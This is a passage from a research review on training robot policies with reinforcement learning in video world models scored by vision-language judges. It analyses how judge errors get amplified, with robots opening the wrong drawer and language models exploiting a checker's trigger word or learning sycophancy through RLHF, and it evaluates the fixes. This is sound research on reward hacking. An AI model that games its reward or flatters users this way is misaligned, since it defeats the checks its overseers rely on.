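A more serious weakness for robot manipulation is that several world models can make the same mistake. If every training recording of a closing gripper ends with the object in the air, all of the models may predict a lift when the real grasp would miss. A method that penalizes disagreement between models would then apply no penalty, and adding models trained on the same recordings wouldn't help, because those recordings contain no failed grasps.

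Training several copies of a video model with billions of parameters also takes a lot of compute. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) instead uses one world model with several small networks that estimate future reward, and it lowers an action sequence's score when their estimates disagree. It uses this penalty to choose actions in simulated control tasks, which are much easier to predict than camera video. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts Yu and colleagues' penalty to train policies for real robots.

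### Starting near the point of failure

Zhou and colleagues adapt MBPO's idea to video models, using imagined rollouts that still reach the end of the task. Some of these rollouts start shortly before the moment when the original policy tends to fail. For these, the world model receives real images from a recorded attempt, namely the first image and the last four before the rollout starts. The researchers choose one starting time, or keyframe, for each task, so they don't have to search every recording for one.

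From there the rollout continues until the task succeeds or fails, which gives the judge an outcome to score. The world model doesn't have to generate the whole approach to the object before the grasp, so fewer errors can build up. Their version of GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of steps, which gives each step in a short rollout more weight than a step in a long one.

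Keyframes come from attempts by an earlier policy, so they may miss the situations where the improved policy fails. A rollout that starts from a keyframe just before the grasp also gives no practice in reaching the object.

Zhou and colleagues trained policies with and without keyframe starts on two groups of LIBERO tasks. Policies trained with keyframe starts succeeded in 84.2% of attempts on the Spatial tasks and 80.8% on the Object tasks, compared with 81.6% and 77.8% for policies trained without them. The original policy had succeeded in 63.6% and 36.4% of attempts, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system. Zhou and colleagues also report no measure of variation between training runs for the differences of about three points.

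Their other two safeguards, the permanent first image and the noise on recent frames, make the video itself more stable. The next table shows how video quality, measured by FVD (lower is better), changed at three video lengths without each safeguard and with only one frame of context.

| Version of the world model | 128 frames | 256 frames | 512 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.0 | 63.9 | 73.5 |
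| Without the permanent first image | 86.1 | 86.0 | 123.5 |
| With only one frame of context | 79.6 | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| Without noise on recent frames | 58.8 | 61.7 | 77.3 |

The permanent first image made a large difference at every length. The benefit of the noise is less clear, because the version without it had a slightly better FVD at 256 frames. The noise slightly improved LPIPS, which compares individual images, at all three lengths, and the improvement was larger in longer videos. With only 24 test recordings, small differences in FVD may be due to chance.

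Zhou and colleagues didn't train policies in these altered world models, so it is unknown how much either safeguard reduces exploitation. Even in the complete system, the gap between imagined and real success narrowed only after they retrained the world model on new rollouts.

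## How reinforcement learning amplifies a judge's mistakes

Even if every image is accurate, a policy can earn reward without succeeding, because the judge also makes mistakes. The harm depends more on whether the policy can learn to cause these mistakes than on how many there are.

### Errors that only slow learning

Suppose a judge accepts successes at rate a and failures at rate b, whatever the robot did in them. If the policy succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, its expected reward is

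ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

As long as the judge accepts successes at a higher rate (a) than failures (b), a policy that succeeds more often also earns more reward on average. The judge's errors shrink the differences in reward between policies but don't change their ranking. For example, the yes/no judge that Guo and colleagues tested accepted 68% of successes and 44% of failures. If a policy improved from 46% to 87% success, its average reward from that judge would rise only from 0.55 to 0.65.

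In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze how such errors affect a simplified version of GRPO. They define J as a − b and show that the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At 46% success, this gap is about 0.48 with the yes/no judge and 2.01 with a perfect one, so learning starts at roughly a quarter of the speed it would with a perfect judge. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, it gets worse. They saw the same pattern when they trained a language model to write Python programs and flipped some of its rewards at random.

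In this theory, noise affects only the speed of learning as long as J is positive. Real training runs stop after a fixed budget, so slow learning can still mean a worse policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that reward language models. In one of these studies, a model trained on mathematics with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

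Training can compensate for a judge's errors if the error rates are known. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One uses the rates of both false positives and false negatives, and the other needs only the rate of false negatives. Both assume that the judge is equally likely to mistake any failure for a success. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

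### When some failures score higher than others

The formula no longer holds if b depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a judge gives an average score of 0.70 to successes, 0.65 to attempts that open the wrong drawer and 0.30 to all other failures. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time and opens the wrong drawer 10% of the time has an average score of 0.455. A policy that succeeds 25% of the time and opens the wrong drawer 40% of the time has an average score of 0.54. The second policy scores higher despite succeeding less often, even though the judge's average score for successes is higher than for either kind of failure.

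Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by training language models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and adding deliberate mistakes to a correct checker. In one version, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". OLMo3-7B learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model mostly put that word before a proper calculation, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

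The result depended on how often the model already used the trigger and on whether its answers that used it were better or worse than average. The checker's overall error rate predicted the result poorly. A checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one made learning level off too early. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept such answers on only one side of the correct one, it made fewer errors at the start of training, but the model ended up worse.

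### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues looked for the same effect in robots. In their main task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further.

The researchers trained diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of movements. They used PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO was developed, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. In the main condition, a frozen copy of Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt, and that estimate was the reward. For comparison, they trained other policies with a reward based on the drawer's true opening, which the simulator records.

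All of this training took place in a physics simulator, with no learned world model that could hallucinate, so the judge was the only source of error in the reward. The simulator also recorded what happened in each attempt, which let the researchers count outcomes without relying on the judge.

From the same starting policy, Robometer training raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6 (margin of error 3.6). The table gives the rates after training, averaged over three to five runs per reward, with 512 test attempts per policy. The last two columns show results on a real robot arm for policies trained only in the simulator.

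| Reward used in training | Success, simulator | Wrong object, simulator | Success, real robot | Wrong object, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

RoboReward-8B had the same effect as Robometer, so the problem isn't limited to one judge. Each real-robot percentage comes from 120 trials. The Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 14 percentage points more often than the completion policies (95% interval of about 4 to 25 points), so the size of the effect on real robots is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

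Liang and colleagues trained a real robot with RoboReward, which gave top scores to attempts with the wrong object. Those scores ended the attempts early and reinforced the mistake. Success rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% when Robometer gave the rewards. But Robometer has the same weakness on the drawer task. Its training recipe ends an attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment by Luo and colleagues, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

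### How training changes the mix of outcomes

A simple rule explains why successes and wrong-object failures increase together. Reinforcement learning often seeks a high average reward while penalizing the policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that strikes the best balance satisfies

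new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we have to rescale the results to add up to 100%. A smaller β allows a larger change.

The calculation below uses the invented scores from above, β = 0.3, and the starting policy's outcome rates, which are 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures.

| Outcome | Old frequency | Score | exp(score / 0.3) | Product | New frequency |
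|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.70 | 10.31 | 177 | 36% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.65 | 8.73 | 123 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.30 | 2.72 | 187 | 38% |

Wrong-object failures score below successes, but they become much more common because they score far above the other failures. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all attempts, here 0.42. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models. A model learns to agree with users' false beliefs if agreeing earns more reward on average than correcting them.

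The order of the two top scores matters more when training is stronger. The next table repeats the calculation with smaller values of β, first with the scores above and then with the scores for successes and wrong-object failures swapped.

| β | Success | Wrong object | Success, scores swapped | Wrong object, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 25% | 31% | 30% |
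| 0.1 | 64% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 23% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

With the original scores, wrong-object failures decline again once few low-scoring failures are left to be replaced. With the scores swapped, success more than doubles and then collapses, so an early rise in success doesn't show whether it will last.

Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse in a restricted version of the drawer task, in which the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one run, GRPO with Robometer's scores reduced successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. A second run gave almost the same result.

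They also applied the rule to 512 real scores from the starting policy in the main experiment, choosing β to match the increase in reward that training achieved. The rule gave rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured rises, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The rule can only change how often the policy does things it already does, whereas training can also produce new behaviour, which may explain why the rule underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures.

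### Why the usual checks miss the problem

Developers commonly trust a judge if it separates successes from failures on test videos and if the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

Its overall AUROC of 0.85 hides the problem because most failures are easy to recognize. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong object (17%) and 352 did not (83%). Robometer's AUROC was 0.54 for successes against wrong-object failures and 0.91 for successes against other failures. The overall figure is the weighted average:

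0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

The success rate does not reveal the problem, for a different reason. Training replaces low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-object failures, so the two can rise together. In a study with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared the same test attempts before and after training. Over five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

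To find out why Robometer scored these failures so highly, they changed the instruction and scored the same videos again. For "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so its scores do depend on the kind of task. But for "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer detected that a drawer had opened but not that it was the wrong one.

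### A prediction made before training

The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, so it can forecast which mistakes will grow. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of two positions, even if it was the wrong cube.

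Before training, the researchers recorded a prediction for each of three arrangements. They expected wrong stacks to increase when the correct cube was in the first position and a nearly red cube was in the second. They expected no such increase when the two cubes were swapped. In the third arrangement, the correct cube was in the first position, but the other cube was sometimes blue. Robometer gave low scores to blue stacks, and the policy chose its position in much the same way for both colours. The researchers therefore expected training on both colours together to favour the correct cube.

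| Position of correct cube | Other cube | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated wrong stacks, so the increase came from Robometer's scores.

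The forecast depends on choosing the right comparison. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the researchers compared its score with the overall average. In the stacking task, picking up the wrong cube mainly replaced picking up the correct one, so they compared the scores of wrong and correct stacks. Using the overall average would have produced the wrong forecast for the second arrangement, where wrong stacks from the first position scored about 0.52, well above the average of 0.34, but still disappeared.

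Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that developers can run before training. They collect attempts from the starting policy, label the outcome of each, and compare the judge's average scores across outcomes. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in their experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies, although the researchers made two of them after training.

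Its main weakness is that someone has to know which kinds of failure to label. Guan and colleagues found that a judge accepted cubes held just below the rim of a tray. The check would miss this error if the labels grouped these cases with all other failures. It would also miss mistakes that the starting policy rarely makes.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also changed the reward so that moving the wrong object no longer helps. After each attempt, their program takes the simulator's record of the eight frames that Robometer will score, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frames again. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show that drawer in its starting position. This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from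 0.64 to 0.61.

On the drawer task, training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the new drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

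Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back didn't solve the problem, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre, failed on the drawer task. The starting policy nudged another drawer by at least that much in 85 of its 88 successes. Training under this rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

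The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that stores the position of every object. Neither a real camera nor a world model that generates only video provides that record. Editing the unwanted movement out of an imagined rollout would require another model, which could make its own mistakes. The repair also leaves the named object where it is, so it wouldn't help with a judge that accepts the right cube while the gripper is still holding it. And because it erases all changes to other objects, it hides side effects, such as a glass the robot knocks over.

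Where labels are available, a separate success classifier can do a similar job. On the drawer task, training the second starting policy with rewards from a classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures.

### False positives and false negatives

A wrong-object failure that gets a high score is a false positive. Researchers had already asked whether false positives generally do more harm than false negatives in earlier vision-language rewards, which measured how closely an agent's recent images matched an instruction. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such rewards to train agents in the game-like environments Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. On average, these agents scored 41% to 49% lower than agents rewarded only for exploring new situations.

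Huang and colleagues compared the effects of missing rewards and false rewards. They began with correct rewards for reaching each subgoal, then either removed some of these or added small false rewards in parts of the map. The false rewards reduced the final scores more. The comparison is inexact, because removing a subgoal's reward and adding false rewards to an area are different kinds of change. Huang and colleagues also caution that true rewards were very rare in their tasks, which may exaggerate the harm from false ones.

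Their remedy gives a reward only once, when the match is very close, and reduces it if the same instruction earns rewards too often. With one of their two reward models, this raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0, so stricter rewards can also hold an agent back.

Rad and colleagues compared false negatives and false positives more closely by changing the mix of errors while keeping J the same. With J at 0.3, the language model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when rewards were correct. The 1.4-point difference between the two mixes is small compared with the 4.8 and 6.2 points lost to incorrect rewards.

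A calculation suggests why the balance might depend on how good the policy is. Suppose a strict judge accepts 30% of successes and no failures, while a lenient one accepts every success and 70% of failures. Both have a J of 0.3. If the policy succeeds in 10% of attempts, 86% of the attempts the lenient judge accepts are failures. If the policy succeeds in 90% of attempts, 86% of the attempts the strict judge rejects are successes, so GRPO penalizes many good attempts.

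The difference can be much larger if the errors follow a pattern the policy can learn. A policy can often find a way around false negatives, but it still has to solve the task. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject every answer in English, one model learned to give correct answers in Chinese. A false positive lets the policy earn the reward without solving the task.

A policy cannot avoid some false negatives by changing how it does the task. If a judge never recognizes that a peg is fully inserted, every attempt at that task gets the same verdict, and GRPO learns nothing from it. False negatives may also be most common on the hardest tasks, where good examples are rarest. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter.

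Reinforcement learning doesn't always make false positives more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models to write programs, using either a weak set of tests that accepted some wrong programs or a much larger set. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But models trained with the two sets differed by only 0.20 points on new problems, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 400 training steps.

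One likely reason is that each wrong program passed the weak tests of one particular problem, so there was no general trick to learn. Opening the upper drawer, by contrast, works in every attempt at the drawer task. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their review that an error's harm depends mainly on whether the policy can find and repeat it. Their evidence comes from language models, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained one used the Qwen family. The robot experiments by Luo and colleagues fit the same explanation but cover only two tasks.

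Occasional correct rewards can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker in one of every ten training steps was enough to prevent learning from levelling off too early. For the trigger that caused a collapse, they needed the correct checker in every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

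## Filtering and weighting imagined rollouts

A correct checker requires the true outcome of an attempt, and the re-rendering that Luo and colleagues used requires the position of every object. An imagined rollout provides neither, so developers must use only the generated video and the actions to decide how far to trust it. They can demand more confidence from the judge, generate the rollout a second time, give doubtful rollouts less reward, or use another kind of judge.

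### Raising the threshold

Guo and colleagues found that their judge's plain yes/no answers were too optimistic, so VLAW accepts a rollout only if the judge's probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 trajectories they labelled by hand.

| Rule | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accepted trajectories that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes/no answer | 15 of 22 | 8 of 18 | 65% |
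| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 of 22 | 2 of 18 | 83% |

The sample is small, so 2 of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 35%. Guo and colleagues also don't say whether the 40 videos were real or generated, and blur in generated videos could change both rates.

Putting the new rates into the earlier contamination formula shows how much the stricter rule depends on the world model. The table again assumes 1,000 imagined rollouts from a policy that succeeds 46% of the time.

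| World model | Rule | Accepted | Accepted and would work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before update | Yes/no | 617 | 306 | 50% |
| Before update | Above 0.8 | 361 | 199 | 55% |
| After update | Yes/no | 545 | 299 | 55% |
| After update | Above 0.8 | 257 | 188 | 73% |

With the old world model, the stricter rule discards a third of the good rollouts and raises their share of those kept by only five points. If an invented grasp looks as convincing as a real one, the judge gives both the same probability of "yes", so a higher threshold removes both in the same proportion. In that case, no threshold could raise the share above 59%, which is what a perfect judge would reach.

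With the updated model, the rule mainly leaves a smaller but purer set of rollouts. Generating about 1.6 times as many rollouts would make up the number of good examples lost and takes only computing time, but it might not restore their variety. If the judge's confidence is low whenever the arm hides the eggplant, a strict threshold removes nearly all such rollouts, however many the world model generates.

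Under GRPO, a stricter judge also reduces the learning signal. If a policy that succeeds in 10% of attempts is trained in the updated model, the stricter judge would accept about 16% of its rollouts. If the verdicts were independent, about a quarter of groups of eight would contain no accepted rollout and so provide no signal, compared with about 1% under the yes/no rule.

The threshold can also be set from labelled data. Huang and colleagues set theirs using the scores of known matches between behaviour and instruction, so that a chosen share of true matches passes. This limits how many successes the judge rejects, but not how many failures it accepts.

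### Generating the same rollout twice

In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train policies on tasks absent from their world model's training data, which makes hallucination more likely. Their system, RAW-Dream, uses Qwen3-VL as the judge without further training. The judge evaluates each video five times, and a rollout counts as a success only if at least four of the five verdicts are positive. A short prompt worked better than one with detailed criteria for robots, because the detailed criteria made the judge reject too many successes.

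Voting reduces randomness in the judge's answers. Wang and colleagues address randomness in the world model by replaying the actions of every accepted rollout with fresh noise in the video generator. If the judge rejects the new video, the system treats the original success as unreliable and replaces that rollout's reward with the mean of the others in its group. This makes the rollout's advantage zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages its actions. If more than two of the eight rollouts in a group fail the check, the system drops the whole group.

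Suppose a sequence of actions produces an accepted video with probability q, so two independent videos are both accepted with probability q². Sound actions with q = 0.9 pass this check 81% of the time, while actions that only occasionally produce a video that looks successful, with q = 0.3, pass 9% of the time. But if the world model generates the same false success almost every time, with q = 0.95, the actions still pass 90% of the time. The check therefore catches hallucinations only when they vary between videos. Similarly, several world models trained on the same successes can all make the same mistake.

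Wang and colleagues tested the check on four groups of LIBERO tasks. They used two world models, one trained without data from these tasks and one trained with a single demonstration of each task.

| Task group | Starting policy | No task data, no check | No task data, with check | Demonstrations, no check | Demonstrations, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 54.6% | 64.0% | 65.8% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
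| Object | 46.4% | 46.0% | 47.2% | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| Goal | 52.2% | 56.8% | 60.2% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
| Long | 20.2% | 30.8% | 35.8% | 30.8% | 36.6% |
| Average | 43.4% | 49.4% | 52.3% | 54.5% | 57.1% |

Each result comes from 500 test attempts, so a single difference of less than about six points could be chance. But all eight comparisons favour the check, and the largest gains are on the longest tasks, where random errors have the most time to build up. Because the world model replays only the accepted rollouts, the check makes video generation take about 1.3 times as long. Adding the demonstrations to the world model's training data helped more than the check did, raising the average by 5.1 points even without the check.

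The check did not prevent a decline on the Object tasks. For the policy trained in the world model without task data, success in the simulator fell from 53.2% after ten training steps to 46.0% after twenty without the check, and from 49.0% to 47.2% with it. Wang and colleagues stopped training on these tasks after twenty steps because the groups tended to become all successes. They report this tendency for the Object tasks in general, but if it also happened in this world model, the policy was succeeding in almost every imagined rollout while succeeding less than half the time in the simulator.

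### Lowering the reward for doubtful video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep doubtful rollouts but reduce their reward. A separate network estimates how much the world model has hallucinated in each chunk of eight frames. They train this network as follows:

1. The world model replays recorded actions from successful and failed attempts.
2. A program compares each generated chunk with the real recording. It measures how similar the images are to a pretrained vision network, DINOv3, and whether depth and motion match. A fourth measure, MUSIQ, rates the quality of the generated images alone.
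3. The program scales each measure to lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and subtracts their average from 1. The result is the chunk's hallucination score.
4. The network learns to predict this score from the generated frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout.

The real recording is necessary only for training, so the network can score imagined rollouts that have no real counterpart. If R is the judge's reward for a chunk and H is the predicted hallucination score, the new reward is

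R̂ = (1 − αH)R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO then calculates advantages from the new rewards.

Suppose the judge accepts three rollouts in a group of eight, and the rewarded chunks have hallucination scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. With α = 0.3, the rewards are 0.97, 0.97 and 0.85. The two cleaner successes get an advantage of +1.29, the doubtful one gets +1.04, and each rejected rollout gets −0.72. With α = 1, the doubtful success still gets +0.51. So training still encourages a false success, though less strongly, unless its reward falls below the group's average.

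The formula also penalizes only the chunks that carry reward. If the world model hallucinates a grasp early in the rollout but the reward comes at the end, the score for the hallucinated grasp has no effect.

When the judge accepts all eight rollouts, the policy learns nothing from them without the penalty. If seven have a hallucination score of 0.10 and one has 0.14, the penalty and GRPO's scaling give the last one an advantage of −2.47, whatever the value of α. A small difference in estimated video quality therefore has as much influence as a difference between success and failure. This could steer the policy away from unreliable predictions, but it could also discourage good movements that the world model renders slightly less well.

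Chen and colleagues tested the network on 50 chunks, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated. Its AUROC was 0.94, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.99. Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, so the hallucinated chunks tended to look better than the accurate ones. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the score that the network learns to predict. The other measures compare whole images, so they may barely change when an eggplant slips out of the gripper. Chen and colleagues describe the score as a proxy that doesn't guarantee correct physics.

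They then trained policies for 200 steps in a fixed world model, with and without the penalty.

| Task group | Starting policy | Without penalty | With penalty (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Average | 48.7% | 60.9% | 63.7% |

Most of the average gain comes from the Spatial tasks, where training with the penalty was also ahead by 11.6 points after 80 steps and 9.8 after 120. On the Object tasks, each version led at some point during training. The Goal tasks did better with α = 1, at 66.2%, but finding this required tests in the simulator that stands in for reality. The strongest competing method is a version of WoVR without updates to the world model. Its figures are identical to those without the penalty, so the 2.8-point lead over it adds no evidence beyond the ablation.

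In tests of two tasks on a real robot, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the starting policy. The three-trial difference from WoVR could easily be due to chance.

### Other sources of reward

A small classifier can replace the vision-language model if there are enough labelled examples. *WMPO* (2025) trains one on real trajectories, using the ends of successful attempts as positive examples and clips from failures or from earlier in successful attempts as negative ones. The classifier scores overlapping clips throughout the video and accepts the rollout if any clip scores above a threshold. This catches successes that happen before the end, but a failed rollout passes if even one of its clips is misclassified. If each clip of a failure had a 1% chance of passing and a rollout contained 50 independent clips, 39% of failures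 would pass. Real clips overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a threshold that works for single clips may be too lenient for whole rollouts. *WMPO* chooses its threshold by validation.

Zhou and colleagues compared a small classifier, which marks each predicted frame as success or failure, with a Qwen3-VL model they had trained to estimate progress. The larger model takes four consecutive frames and the instruction and outputs a level from 0 to 10, which is divided by ten to get the reward. Policies learned faster at first with the progress reward but ended at a similar success rate. Rollouts with it took about three times as long, so they used the classifier in their main experiments.

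The progress labels may explain part of this result. Zhou and colleagues label every frame of a failed attempt level 0, and frames before a success levels 1 to 9, based on how soon the success follows. Two nearly identical images of a gripper approaching an eggplant can therefore have very different labels, depending on what happened later.

A classifier needs more than a few demonstrations. Wang and colleagues trained one on ten successful demonstrations for each task group, with early clips and clips from other tasks as negative examples. They compared it with Qwen3-VL and with Robometer, whose training data included the test tasks. None of these runs used the replay check.

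| Reward source | Average success, world model without task data | Average success, world model with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on ten demonstrations | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-VL without further training | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Robometer | 50.6% | 53.2% |

Training with the classifier left the policies below their starting average of 43.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the classifier was trained only on clean demonstrations but had to judge a world model's imperfect videos.

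A judge's accuracy on real videos did not reliably predict how useful its rewards were. On real attempts at the Goal tasks, Qwen3-VL accepted 24.5% of successes, and 61.1% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. Robometer's figures were only 8.9% and 27.5%. Yet in the world model without task data, Robometer produced the better policy on these tasks, with 61.8% success against 56.8% for Qwen3-VL. In the other world model, Qwen3-VL produced the better policy, with 58.2% against 53.2%.

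*VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward on comparing imagined rollouts with reference trajectories, not on a verdict of success or failure. This comparison can distinguish between rollouts that a judge would simply reject. However, it requires suitable references, and a good solution may look different from the reference. Rollouts would also score well if the world model generated a familiar success regardless of the robot's actions.

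### Better policies with harder failures

A filter that works on the first policy's rollouts may work less well on a later policy's. Guan and colleagues studied this with a small, scripted policy in a physics simulator, so the rollouts contained no hallucinations. The policy is a probability distribution over settings such as where to place a cube, how low to hold it and whether to let go. In each round, the policy makes 100 attempts, a filter selects some, and the researchers refit the distribution to the settings used in those attempts.

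In the main experiment, the policy had to place a cube in a tray. The filter used the simulator's record to select true successes. Qwen3.8-27B judged the attempts from the low front camera, but its verdicts did not affect training. One comparison group did not learn, and the other refitted the distribution to every attempt. The table averages 20 runs of each kind over five rounds.

| Measure | No learning | Refit to all attempts | Refit to true successes |
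|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended with the cube hovering | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover the judge accepted | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training on true successes made failures that the judge accepted much rarer, but the judge missed a larger share of the hovers that remained. The judge had not changed, but more of the remaining hovers were below the rim, where it misses them most often. A false-positive rate measured before training can therefore underestimate the rate after training, even if the policy never learns from the judge.

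Selecting successes explains only part of the change, as the refit-only group shows. The initial policy chose heights evenly between 4 and 50 millimetres, while the refitted distribution is skewed towards low heights. Refitting alone raised the share of accepted hovers by 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 15.4), and selecting true successes added another 8.6 (1.4 to 15.8). Selection may also have moved more hovers below the rim than refitting did, but the interval for the difference (−0.7 to 14.6 points) includes zero.

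The design of the policy may also have contributed. Its probability of releasing the cube is capped at 98%, so even a well-trained policy sometimes keeps holding on. The policy uses one height setting whether or not it releases the cube, so learning to release cubes near the tray floor also lowers the cubes it keeps holding. A neural policy might not link the two heights in this way. Guan and colleagues established the effect for only one judge, task and camera.

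### When the judge selects the training data

Guan and colleagues also used the judge to select the training attempts, testing two judges, two tasks and two cameras. Final success ranged from 75.6% to 96.4% across the eight combinations, compared with 97.0% when they used the simulator to select. When they replaced each judge's verdicts with ones that were wrong at random, at that judge's measured error rates, success stayed between 94.6% and 96.4%. Errors lowered success far more when they favoured particular failures than when they were random.

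A later experiment tested this more directly by shuffling the judge's acceptances among the successes and, separately, among the failures. Each round kept the same number of correct and false acceptances, but the false ones no longer favoured one type of failure. When Qwen3-VL-8B judged the tray task from the front, the final success rate was 75.8% with the real verdicts, and the cube ended up behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts. With the shuffled verdicts, those figures were 92.8% and 1.2%. The harm from the real pattern was clear in only four of the eight combinations. Each combination had five runs, and once two runs had diverged, the judge was no longer assessing the same attempts in both.

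The researchers then tried three safeguards. The first was a stricter threshold, set to let through at most 5% of the failure type that the judge had accepted most often in earlier tests. The second was to ask the judge whether the gripper still held the cube and reject the attempt if it answered yes. The third was to show the judge an image from a second camera whenever it accepted the first image, and to accept the attempt only if both passed. The table shows final success.

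| Judge | Task and camera | Judge alone | Grasp question | Stricter threshold | Second camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack, oblique | 85.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack, oblique | 87.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray, oblique | 84.6% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray, low front | 75.6% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
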